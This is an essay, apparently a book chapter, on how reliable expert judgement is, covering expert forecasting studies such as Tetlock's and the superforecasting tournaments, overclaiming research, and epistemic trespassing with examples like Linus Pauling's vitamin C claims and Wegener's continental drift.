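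A task does not need every feature in the left-hand column. Weather forecasters do well, for example, even though the weather changes constantly. Some features may also result from expertise rather than cause it. A profession has good decision aids partly because somebody already understood its problems well enough to build them. The list is therefore more useful for deciding which experts to trust than for explaining how they became trustworthy.

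### Why experts lose to simple formulas

Experts know more than beginners and often notice things that beginners miss, yet in many fields their predictions are no better than those of a simple formula. Camerer and Johnson (1991), in *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, tried to explain why. They reviewed research in which people used a set of known facts to predict outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or an applicant would do well at university.

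The formula in these studies is usually a regression equation, which gives each fact a fixed weight based on past cases and adds up the results. According to Hambrick's (1998) summary of the chapter, such equations quite often predict more accurately than experts. Training improved predictions in some fields, but further professional experience did not. In some kinds of clinical assessment, professionals and graduate students did equally well, and both did better than novices. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at finding lesions in abnormal lungs.

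Camerer and Johnson put much of the blame on rules that make the importance of one fact depend on another. An admissions tutor might consider only applicants with a grade average above 3.0 and a test score above 1200. This rule rejects an applicant with 2.9 and 1550 but accepts one with 3.1 and 1210. A formula that gives equal weight to grades (out of 4) and test scores (out of 1600) would score the first applicant well above the second, because her higher test score more than makes up for her slightly lower grades.

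Experts like rules of this kind because they are easy to use and make good stories. The rules can also explain almost any past case. Six facts about an applicant can be paired in 15 ways, so an expert looking back at a surprising success can usually find some combination that seems to account for it. That combination may not help predict how the next applicant will do.

Inconsistency also causes errors in judgement. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how they weighted the 11 test scales. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but unlike the clinician, it always gave the same answer for the same profile.

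The advantage of formulas over human judgement is easy to exaggerate. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas did better than people in 63 of the studies and worse in 8, and the other 65 found no difference. The formulas were often wrong too. They tend to do better when the useful signs are weak, because statistical analysis can detect weak signs and a formula applies them consistently. When a sign is strong and simple, people with enough practice and accurate feedback usually find it themselves.

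### Tetlock's twenty-year test

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether experts could predict world events. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he got the idea during the Cold War, when he was the most junior member of a committee on which famous experts confidently contradicted each other about the Soviet Union. He recruited 284 experts with an average of more than 12 years' experience and collected 82,361 probability estimates over 20 years. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, first published in 2005, reports the results.

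Most questions had three possible answers. For example, Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that an expert might have to divide the probability among GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. This is probably why Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* counts only about 28,000 predictions, since 82,361 divided by three is roughly 27,500.

The average expert barely did better than someone who gave each answer a one-third chance and, according to Cato Unbound, did slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so some knowledge helped, but more soon stopped making a difference. Menand reports in *Everybody's an Expert* that specialists were not significantly better than experts on other subjects at forecasting events in the region they studied. Tetlock saw no reason to expect leading academics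 to do better than attentive newspaper readers.

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post on the book, reports a mild negative correlation between how well known experts were and how accurate their forecasts were. One plausible reason is that journalists prefer guests who give clear, dramatic answers, and those guests are more likely to be overprecise.

How the experts thought mattered more than their fame or politics. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many small things. Hedgehogs might explain every event by the failures of central planning or the decline of American power. Foxes combine several explanations, expect some of them to conflict, and change their minds more easily. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination.

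Part of the difference between foxes and hedgehogs was in how they reacted to surprises. Tetlock asked experts in advance how likely various events would be if their view of the world was right and how likely if a rival view was right. He used their answers to calculate how far they should change their minds afterwards. Foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs only 19%. If the evidence required an expert's confidence in a claim to rise from 30% to 70%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 54% and a typical hedgehog at about 38%. Many experts, hedgehogs more than foxes, also misremembered their forecasts as having been closer to what happened, which made it harder for them to learn from their mistakes.

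Some simple rules did no better than the experts, so someone who wants to replace experts with a simple rule still has to choose the right one. In the scores that *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reproduces, hedgehogs got −0.025, worse than random guessing at −0.01. A rule based on how often similar outcomes had happened in the recent past also got −0.025, and a broader version of it got −0.045.

Kahneman and Klein took the failure of Tetlock's 284 experts as evidence that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody could say how. This is a good argument that nobody can make detailed forecasts decades ahead, but the experts' failure does not prove that nobody could have done better than they did. Within a few years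 Tetlock had found people who did better on questions about the nearer future.

### How the tournaments found superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament between five university-based teams and a control group. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) describes how the project took the top-scoring 2% of its volunteer forecasters after the first year, called them superforecasters, and put them to work together in small teams.

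Some of the top 2% of forecasters in any year will have been lucky. If luck alone explained their results, only about 2% of them would be expected to reach the top 2% again the following year. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner say that about 70% did. The superforecasters' later results do not measure talent alone, though, because working with other excellent forecasters probably improved their forecasts.

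The tournament asked hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. Superforecasters therefore showed their skill on fairly uncertain events in the near future. The tournament did not test whether they can tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand, or forecast thirty years ahead.

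Even on short-term questions, superforecasters are far from perfect. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores from ForecastBench, which compares human and AI forecasters. Someone who always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Ordinary people average 62.8 and superforecasters 68.9. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all happened would also score 68.9, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.10. The best AI forecasting systems score 68.8, but they answered later questions than the superforecasters did, and ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty gets less reliable with time.

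### Intelligence analysts and social scientists

For *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found very good calibration and discrimination. The analysts did well even though Shanteau lists their profession among the poor performers and they forecast the kind of events that Tetlock's experts predicted poorly. When they erred, they were mostly underconfident, and more so on harder questions, which is the reverse of the usual laboratory pattern.

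Several differences between the studies could explain this. Tetlock's experts answered a researcher's questions and faced few consequences for being wrong. The analysts had more reason to be cautious, because officials might act on their reports and managers could challenge what they wrote. They also forecast what their reports called for, so they could leave out questions they had no idea how to answer, while Tetlock's experts couldn't choose their questions. The Canadian results are good evidence that a government can rely on this sort of report, but weaker evidence that the same analysts would do well on questions somebody else picked.

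Social scientists did less well with forecasts about society. Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, ran two tournaments on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. They gave teams historical data and asked for monthly forecasts for the next year. The first tournament had 86 teams, and the second, six months later, had 120. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as the historical average, or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

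The tournaments began in 2020, a year the pandemic may have made unusually hard to predict, though no harder for the teams than for the statistical models. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject they were forecasting, used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data. So expertise helped somewhat, unlike in Tetlock's study, but not enough to make the average team more accurate than a simple projection.

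### Questions with one answer, or none for decades

An expert cannot practise on a question that comes up only once, or get feedback on a forecast for 2060 before that year. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, her intuition about such questions deserves little trust on its own, however confident or experienced she is.

Distance in time is only part of what makes a forecast unreliable. Astronomers can predict an eclipse decades ahead because their theory has already predicted many eclipses correctly. No theory of governments or new technologies has a comparable record. Before relying on a forecast for 2060, we should therefore check whether its method has worked on similar questions whose answers are now known.

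Other people's experience can sometimes replace one's own. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students learn from thousands of past cases before they treat anyone, and pilots practise emergencies in simulators. But somebody must have seen enough cases, or understood the aircraft well enough, to know what to teach, and nobody had that knowledge about BSE in people.

A formula has the same difficulty, because it needs a set of similar past cases and a measurable outcome. Superforecasters need neither, but their record covers only forecasts of less than a year, and Tetlock and Gardner report that the accuracy of experts in the earlier study fell towards chance about five years out. People who are good at one-year forecasts may well be better than most at thirty-year ones, but the tournaments could not test this.

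Specialists can still help by judging the parts of a question on which they get feedback. A vet could have forecast the number of new BSE cases in cattle each month and checked the result, even though she had no way to practise forecasting human deaths. But success with the monthly forecasts may make her more confident about the deaths. Kahneman sees this in finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and very little on long-term ones. They have good reason to feel confident about the short term, but that confidence carries over to questions on which they have no record.

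## Why specialists claim knowledge outside their field

The finance professionals and psychotherapists Kahneman had in mind were answering questions about their own fields, but specialists also give opinions on other subjects. An economist may go on television to talk about a virus, or AI researchers may predict in a survey when machines will be able to do a surgeon's job. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for passing judgement in a field without the relevant evidence or skills.

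Most specialists who claim knowledge outside their field probably aren't trying to mislead anyone. Most of their skill doesn't transfer to a new subject, but they can remain quite confident, and audiences who can't judge their ability often reward that confidence.

### Skill stays where people learned it

In a 1973 study, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed people a chessboard and then asked them to recall where the pieces stood. Chess masters did much better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The masters had learned to recognise groups of pieces that often occur together, which a random board lacks, but their memories were no better in general. Larrick and Feiler report the same pattern in baseball, where experts remember a real sequence of play better than novices do but have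 no better memory for random sequences or for events unrelated to baseball.

Superior performance in one domain transfers very little to others, which Larrick and Feiler describe as one of the main findings of research on expertise. Someone who can escape checkmate is no better than anyone else at detecting fraud. Even a principle that applies in both domains may not transfer. For example, a money manager may know when to cut her losses on an investment but fail to do so in a relationship.

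Existing knowledge can even hinder learning. In a 2002 study by Wood and Lynch, people who already knew a lot about the subject learned less about a new allergy medicine than people who knew little, apparently because they assumed they had nothing to learn. When a cue showed them that the product was new, they paid attention and learned more than the others. A specialist who strays into another field may get no such cue, because the new question often looks like one she has answered before.

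Some general reasoning skills do transfer. Larrick and Feiler describe experiments in which brief training on the law of large numbers (large samples are more reliable than small ones) improved people's reasoning about many everyday problems. In another experiment, training in weighing costs and benefits still helped a month later. So a physicist can reasonably object that a medical study had only 12 patients. But she may not know that the patients who dropped out were probably the sickest, or which of the study's five measurements doctors trust. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, argue that critical thinking transfers well only to subjects people know something about, so it helps them less the further they get from their own field.

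### Claiming to know things that do not exist

Psychologists can test whether people's confidence exceeds their knowledge by asking about things nobody could know. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people about made-up terms. Claiming to know such a term is called overclaiming.

In a first experiment, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*. Twelve terms were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity". The other three, "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit", were invented. The Irish Times' *Your Money* reports that 93% of participants claimed some knowledge of at least one invented term. People who thought they knew a lot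 about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance.

In the next study, which covered several subjects, people who rated their biology knowledge as high overclaimed about biology in particular. Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, gives the likely reason. Someone who knows real words such as "metabolic" may find the made-up term "meta-toxin" familiar, and if she also thinks she is good at biology, she mistakes that familiarity for knowledge.

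Showing off is probably not the main reason participants claimed to know made-up terms. Atir and colleagues warned 49 people that some of the terms would be fictitious, which gave anyone who wanted to look clever a reason to spot the fakes. The warning made people more willing to say they had never heard of a term, but those who rated their own knowledge highly still overclaimed more than the others.

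The last experiment tested whether feeling knowledgeable causes people to claim knowledge they don't have. It randomly assigned participants to an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. The easy quiz made people think they knew more geography, and they then claimed more familiarity with places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon, although the quiz had taught them nothing about Oregon. A few participants may have been thinking of the real Cashmere, in Washington state, but that would have happened in all three groups.

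### Feeling expert and being expert

Fradera's title says that experts are prone to overclaiming, but the 2015 experiments measured how knowledgeable people thought they were. The September 2024 newsletter of an organisational psychology journal (OBHDP, 2024) summarised a later article in which the same three psychologists combined 17 of their own studies. People who actually knew more about a topic were somewhat less likely to overclaim. In a talk published as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, Patton and Dunning (2026) discuss an example in which undergraduates preparing for medical school claim to recognise made-up diseases but doctors do not.

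Specialists who feel expert in their own field usually also have the knowledge, which gives them some protection against claiming to know more than they do. In a neighbouring field they may feel expert without having the knowledge, which puts them in much the same position as the undergraduates.

Studying a new subject can at first make people more likely to claim knowledge they don't have. INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025) describes studies in which Atir and Dunning followed students through a semester. Students who took introductory finance overclaimed knowledge of invented financial terms 56% more at the end of the course than at the beginning, compared with 8% more for students in a class on another topic. In a course on psychology and law, Dunning says, 83% of students ended up claiming some knowledge of legal concepts that the researchers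 had made up. Some of the effect remained two years later. Even one short online lesson about GPS made people more likely to claim knowledge of fake GPS terms. A specialist who spends two weeks reading about epidemics does learn about them, but she may also feel that she knows the parts she didn't read about.

These experiments are limited evidence about specialists. The biology result suggests that people overclaim mainly about the subject they feel expert in, so there is no reason to expect a confident biologist to claim knowledge of tax law that she lacks. The danger is greater when she mistakes a question about medicine or statistics for one about biology.

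Overclaiming may also differ from overconfidence. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* found only a medium-sized correlation between the two. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who overclaimed were not more willing to take risks. Ticking a box to say that "pre-rated stocks" sounds familiar is also a much smaller step than telling the public that a vaccine is unsafe.

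### What trained people forget

People can also misjudge how much they still know about a subject they once studied. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil asked people how well they could explain various things, then had them write full explanations. Many were surprised by how little they could explain.

In the first experiment, people with more education accurately judged how well they understood familiar topics they had not specially studied. In the second, the topics came from their own college major, and the more educated participants overrated their understanding too. The third experiment suggested that this happened because people remembered having understood the subject but did not notice how much detail they had since forgotten.

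Fisher and Keil's participants had a degree in the subject, which is a weaker kind of expertise than daily practice gives. A working cardiologist probably remembers how the heart pumps, but she may have last studied infectious disease at medical school. When a journalist calls about an outbreak, she could be in the same position as those graduates.

In a newer study, *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning tested people on climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident than non-experts overall, and more confident in their correct answers. But they were at least as confident as non-experts in their wrong answers, and no better at giving higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones.

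An invented example shows how these findings, which seem to conflict, can both be true. Suppose an expert answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Her confidence averages 90% on those and 75% on the 20 she gets wrong, for an overall average of 87%, which is 7 points too high. A non-expert gets 50 right, with average confidence of 75%, and 50 wrong, with average confidence of 70%. His overall average is 72.5%, which is 22.5 points too high. The expert is much less overconfident overall, but only because she is wrong less often, and she is more confident than he is in her wrong answers.

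Now suppose she answers 100 questions in a neighbouring field and gets only 40 right. If she is as confident in her right answers as before, and as confident in her wrong ones, her confidence averages 81%, which is 41 points too high. Han and Dunning tested experts only on their own subjects, and she would probably be less confident in a new one. But her confidence would have to fall a great deal for her to stay as well calibrated as she was in her own field.

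### What audiences reward

Listeners have some reason to trust a confident speaker, because confidence correlates modestly with performance, but they often have little else to go on. The World Economic Forum's *What's the link between intelligence and confidence?* (2014) says that the public treats projected confidence as a sign of credibility, and argues that broadcasters make this worse when they pair a climate scientist with a confident blogger for the sake of balance.

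In a 2019 article in *Nature Communications*, Alexander Petersen and colleagues compared 386 prominent people who reject mainstream climate science with 386 leading climate scientists. They found that the first group appeared in 49% more media articles, but only about 1% more when they counted mainstream outlets alone. Some difference in publicity was likely from the start, because the team took many of the first group from lists of people already active in public debate and chose the scientists by how often other researchers cited them.

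The evidence on prizes is better. In an experiment that Jürgen Huber and colleagues published in 2022, researchers reviewed a finance paper that Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, had written with a little-known junior colleague. All the reviewers read the same text, but some saw only Smith's name, some saw only the colleague's, and some saw no name. Among those who saw the colleague's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's.

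The size of the effect is more striking because the reviewers were experts themselves. But Smith was writing about economics, the subject he won his prize for, so a reviewer could reasonably think his paper was more likely to be sound. The experiment did not test whether a Nobel Prize in economics also makes people trust what the winner says about nutrition. It probably does to some extent, since most readers know that someone has won a Nobel Prize but not exactly what for.

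Fame can also come from luck. Larrick and Feiler cite a 2010 study by Denrell and Fang in which economists whose extreme predictions had come true made much worse predictions later than other economists did. A broadcaster who invites the one economist who foresaw a crash may therefore be choosing a worse-than-average forecaster.

Public attention may then make the specialist even more confident. Laurie Patton, the president of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, suggested in her conversation with Dunning that leaders can become overconfident because people treat them as if they know more than they do. None of the studies described here tested this on famous scientists, but it fits the geography experiment, where answering ten easy questions about American cities could make someone feel like an expert. Years of respectful interviews can probably have the same effect.

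### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

The chemist Linus Pauling had better reason than most to think he could contribute to medicine. In 1949 he and his colleagues showed that people with sickle cell anaemia have an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood. He won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on chemical bonds. He knew far more about molecules, including vitamin C, than almost any doctor.

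In 1966 a biochemist named Irwin Stone advised Pauling in a letter to take large daily doses of vitamin C. Pauling tried it, felt better and thought he caught fewer colds. His 1970 book, *Vitamin C and the Common Cold*, told the public to take a gram or more a day, more than ten times the official American recommendation. Ballantyne and Dunning note that he championed the vitamin's benefits even though medical experts denied them.

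Besides his own experience with colds, Linus Pauling relied heavily on a 1961 trial in which 279 young skiers in the Swiss Alps took either a gram of vitamin C a day or a placebo. The vitamin group had about 45% fewer colds.

In 2013, Harri Hemilä and Elizabeth Chalker reviewed the trials of vitamin C for colds for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Among more than 10,000 people from the general population, taking vitamin C every day made almost no difference to how many caught a cold. It shortened adults' colds by about 8%, or roughly half a day for a cold that lasts a week. Taking it only after a cold had started had no consistent effect. But in five trials with 598 marathon runners, skiers and soldiers training in extreme cold, daily vitamin C cut the risk of a cold by about half.

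The Swiss trial was one of those five. Its result may well have been correct for skiers, but Pauling mistakenly assumed that it applied to everyone else.

Pauling made bolder claims about cancer. In 1976 he and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 dying patients who had taken vitamin C lived about four times as long as 1,000 similar patients from hospital records. They counted survival from the point when doctors had judged a patient to be beyond treatment. If Cameron reached that judgement two months earlier in the disease than other doctors did, his patients would seem to live two months longer even if the vitamin did nothing. They had not assigned patients at random, which would have avoided this problem.

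The Mayo Clinic ran two randomized trials of vitamin C in cancer patients, published in 1979 and 1985, and neither found any benefit. Pauling objected that most patients in the first trial had already had chemotherapy, which he thought had weakened their immune systems. The second trial took patients who had not had chemotherapy, and he then objected that the doctors had stopped the vitamin too soon. Neither trial tested intravenous vitamin C, which Cameron usually gave first and which reaches much higher levels in the blood than the oral doses the clinic used. The trials are good evidence against vitamin C pills as a cancer treatment, but they do not settle whether intravenous treatment helps.

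Pauling lacked experience of clinical research, particularly of how comparisons between two groups of patients can mislead. He would have found this gap hard to notice. Vitamin C is a molecule, and he was one of the world's leading authorities on molecules, so the question must have seemed to belong to his own field. An unknown chemist with the same evidence would probably have had a much smaller audience.

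### Why famous failures do not show how common the error is

People remember Pauling's claims about vitamin C because he was famous and turned out to be mostly wrong. They repeat stories like his but rarely write about a chemist who made a sensible remark about nutrition. A list of ten great scientists who embarrassed themselves outside their field therefore doesn't show how often such scientists fail. The failure rate would be 83% if only 12 had ever ventured outside their field, but 1% if 1,000 had.

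Some specialists have been right about questions outside their field. Luis Alvarez, who won a Nobel Prize for particle physics, proposed in 1980 that an asteroid impact had killed off the dinosaurs. He worked with his son Walter, a geologist, and two nuclear chemists. Many palaeontologists objected, but most scientists now accept that the impact was at least a major cause. Neither a list of such successes nor a list of failures would show how often specialists are right outside their field.

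To measure how often specialists are wrong outside their fields, researchers would need to collect their statements before anyone knew which were true, and compare them with statements the same people made inside their fields. Tetlock's study of political experts came close and found only a small difference between specialists and outsiders, but this is weak evidence that specialists can judge other fields well, because their forecasts in their own fields were poor. Chemists are much more accurate in their own field, so their accuracy could fall much further when they move into medicine.

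## When judging another field is justified

Specialists cannot always stay inside their own field, because many important questions span several. No chemist, vet or geologist has all the training needed to say what killed the dinosaurs or whether a new cattle disease will infect people. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, argues that specialists who answer such questions alone should usually be much less confident than they are. His critics think he is too strict, and some good examples from the history of science support them.

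### Ballantyne's argument

Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a university department. An expert has enough evidence to answer those questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Experts can still be wrong. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken.

Answering a hybrid question requires evidence, skills or both from two or more fields. One of Ballantyne's examples is whether people have free will. Philosophers once treated this question as their own, but neuroscientists and psychologists now study it too.

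A specialist facing a hybrid question may lack the evidence, the skill to interpret it, or both. Suppose a town asks whether a pesticide is making people ill. A doctor who could interpret the residents' medical records may not have them. A chemist may have the records but not know how to interpret them, and an engineer may lack both the records and the skill.

Ballantyne's argument, in outline, is:

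1. A specialist has answered a question that she knows is hybrid.
2. She is an expert in only one of the fields it needs.
3. So she reached her answer without some of the relevant evidence or skills.
4. That is not a reliable or responsible way to answer the question.
5. So she has a reason to be less confident, unless she has a good defence.

This reason concerns how she formed her belief, not the subject itself. A pharmacist who realises she calculated a dose while she had a high fever has learned nothing new about the drug, but she should trust her figure less. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. Ballantyne does not say how far a trespasser's confidence should fall, so someone who is 99% sure cannot work out from his argument whether to move to 95% or to 50%.

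Step 4 is the most doubtful. Ballantyne imagines a mechanic who knows two tests for an engine fault, one taking five minutes and the other taking hours. If the quick test is reliable, she can trust it without running the other. A specialist might say the same about her own field's methods. Ballantyne replies that a specialist who knows the question is hybrid has reason to doubt that one field's methods are enough.

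This reply works if a hybrid question needs both fields. But Ballantyne also describes hybrid questions as ones that experts in different fields could each try to answer with their own resources, and some of these questions need only one field. A chemist can date a parchment by its radioactive carbon without being able to read it, and a historian can date it by the handwriting. Each could learn from the other, but neither is irresponsible for relying on their own field.

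### Why he finds most defences weak

A trespasser might defend judging another field by saying that it has nothing useful to contribute. Ballantyne accepts this defence when the field is astrology. But an outsider is badly placed to tell a worthless field from one she does not understand, and specialists are quick to dismiss each other's work. Many philosophers have told Ballantyne that a famous problem in his own specialism was a waste of time.

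If an expert says that her own field's evidence already settles the question, she has to explain why other experts are still arguing about it.

Ballantyne expects that experts who judge another field will most often defend themselves by saying that their skills carry over to it. Skills can carry over. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Water bends light, so the target was not where it appeared to be, and the experimenters had explained this to some of the boys. When the depth of the target changed, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. In a 1991 study, Samuel Wineburg asked people to interpret conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Historians of other subjects did worse than specialists in American history but better than high-school students.

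Skills can also carry over to problems where they don't apply. In another study, experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number. One boy who answered 36 said the question was easy because he only had to add.

Ballantyne therefore wants trespassers to have a record of good judgement in the new field, just as we would want to hear a classical pianist play jazz before believing he could. A forum post, *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, replies that other records could count too, such as a pianist's history of picking up new styles by ear. The post also argues that knowing statistics and experimental design, and doing a little background reading, is enough to interpret some areas of medicine. Pauling's cancer study supports this to some extent, since a good statistician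 might have noticed its unfair comparison.

Someone whose skills carry over perfectly still lacks the other field's evidence. Ballantyne thinks trespassers should usually learn the other field or make confident claims only about the part they can judge. The philosopher Al Mele, for example, learned enough neuroscience to assess scientists' claims that free will is an illusion. A specialist can also work with someone from the other field who can test her answer. Ballantyne compares this to an easement, a legal right to cross another person's land.

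His advice is about confident opinions, not curiosity. He has no objection to specialists investigating questions outside their field.

### What is wrong with trespassing

DiPaolo (2022) argues that an account of trespassing should also explain what is wrong when trespassers do not admit it. Ballantyne's argument begins with a specialist who knows that her question is hybrid, but Pauling seems to have thought he was well qualified to judge vitamin C. The argument therefore does not clearly apply to him, even though he is Ballantyne's first example.

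DiPaolo also thinks that the explanation of what is wrong with trespassing should depend on the trespasser's expertise. An uncle who lectures his family about epidemics may know as much about them as a physicist who does so on television, but the physicist is more worrying because viewers know she is an expert and often can't tell where her expertise ends. So part of what is wrong with trespassing is what the expert tells other people, and lowering her private confidence would not fix that.

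The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has proposed a guideline that experts who speak outside their field should say that they are not giving expert testimony if people could easily think they are. In one of his examples, a local television reporter asks a meteorologist who specialises in the composition of the atmosphere how global warming will affect marine life. She can answer, but she should first say that the question is outside her expertise.

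One of the 47 climate scientists interviewed for *Advocacy* wanted much the same thing, and was troubled by colleagues who go outside their expertise without saying so. But the interviewees found it hard to say where one area of expertise ends and another begins, and the guideline does not help an expert who does not notice that she has left her field.

### Expert witnesses

Satta (2022) argues in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* that a warning is not enough in court. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV, spat twice in a guard's face while trying to escape. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, which required an act that could have killed the guard, but saliva does not transmit HIV.

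Four people testified as experts on HIV. For the prosecution, an infectious-disease doctor said that the chance of transmission was low but "certainly not zero". A psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon, who had read about HIV on their own, went further and said there were known cases of transmission through saliva. For the defence, a virus specialist who directed an HIV research programme said that nobody had ever shown this. The jury convicted Weeks, and three higher courts upheld the conviction.

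Under Gerken's guideline, the surgeon could have said that HIV was outside her field and then given her opinion anyway. Satta argues that she should not have given it. Jurors listen to many hours of testimony and may remember that she was an expert witness but forget her disclaimer. The judge's decision to let her continue would also suggest that her opinion was worth hearing, because courts normally accept such opinions only from qualified experts.

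Judges can apply Satta's rule without understanding virology, because they only need to compare a witness's training and record with the question. This works best in obvious cases. A judge can easily see that an orthopaedic surgeon is not an HIV specialist, but will find it harder to decide whether a family doctor knows enough to testify about a chronic bowel disease.

Excluding the psychologist and the surgeon might not have saved Weeks. The jury would still have heard a qualified doctor say the chance was "certainly not zero", which could mean one in a hundred or one in a billion.

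### Neighbours and squatters

The philosopher Jamie Watson argued in a 2022 reply to Ballantyne that experts have good reason to judge questions outside their own field more often than Ballantyne allows. Suppose a cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant, but the blood specialist in charge of the patient rejects it because the patient cannot absorb enough food to qualify for one. The blood specialist has overruled an expert on his own subject, but responsibly, because she knows some oncology and knows more than he does about the patient's overall health.

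Watson compares experts to farmers with adjoining land, who do not treat each other as intruders. In his view, an expert has authority in a neighbouring field as far as her competence extends into it. He says this is consistent with Ballantyne's position, so the two disagree mainly about how suspicious to be at the start.

Watson's approach suits hospitals, where colleagues share many cases and can correct each other. It is riskier when experts decide for themselves how far their competence extends, as Pauling did. Watson also accepts that asking experts from neighbouring fields helps little when a problem is new. In early 2020, for example, even epidemiologists disagreed about Covid-19.

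In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who decides where the boundaries between fields are. Ballantyne treats the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on the philosophy of religion. But Dawkins has written mainly about religion for at least a decade, and Smith sees no reason why the subject should belong to philosophers rather than clergy or sociologists. Experts largely certify each other, so a group can occupy a subject without knowing much about it, which Smith calls epistemic squatting.

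It can be hard to say which experts are trespassing on another field, as a Canadian dispute about breast screening shows. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* suggests that trespassing affected the national guideline panel, because kidney specialists chaired it in 2011 and 2018 and it included no breast surgeon, radiologist or oncologist. Radiologists know more about reading mammograms, but the panel also had to weigh the deaths that screening prevents against false alarms and unnecessary treatment. That requires skill in assessing trials, which a kidney specialist may have, and radiologists who assess the trials could be accused of trespassing too.

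Ballantyne can reply that he defines experts by their evidence and skills, not by their profession. But someone still has to judge who has them, and he leaves that problem open.

Smith also complains that Ballantyne ignores the benefits of trespassing. He cites a study in which Marion Poetz, Nikolaus Franke and Martin Schreier asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear comfortable enough for people to wear. Each group was better at thinking of novel solutions for the other groups' gear than for its own.

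Novelty is most useful when bad ideas are easy to test and discard. A roofer can try a new knee pad for a day and throw it away if it doesn't work. But if an outsider wrongly says that a rare danger is negligible, the mistake may go unnoticed for 20 years. Smith's evidence is a good reason to ask outsiders for ideas, but a much weaker reason to trust their probability estimates.

### Two outsiders who were right

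Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist with a doctorate in astronomy, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. Many geologists rejected the idea for decades, until evidence from the sea floor persuaded most of them in the 1960s.

Much of Wegener's evidence came from outside his own field. Palaeontologists had found the same fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, and many geologists explained this by land bridges that had since sunk. Wegener knew this explanation and argued that a bridge of continental rock could not simply sink to the bottom, because continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on denser material.

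Alfred Wegener's training as a meteorologist helped him judge some of the evidence on whether continents move. Ancient glaciers had left traces in India and southern Africa, while Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, had fossils of plants from warm climates. He was well placed to see how hard this was to explain if the land had always been where it is now.

But Wegener was wrong about what moves the continents. He suggested forces caused by the Earth's rotation and the tides, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too weak. Wegener also relied on measurements that implied Greenland was moving away from Europe at more than ten metres a year, when the real figure is about two centimetres. His critics had good objections to his mechanism, although he was right that the continents had moved.

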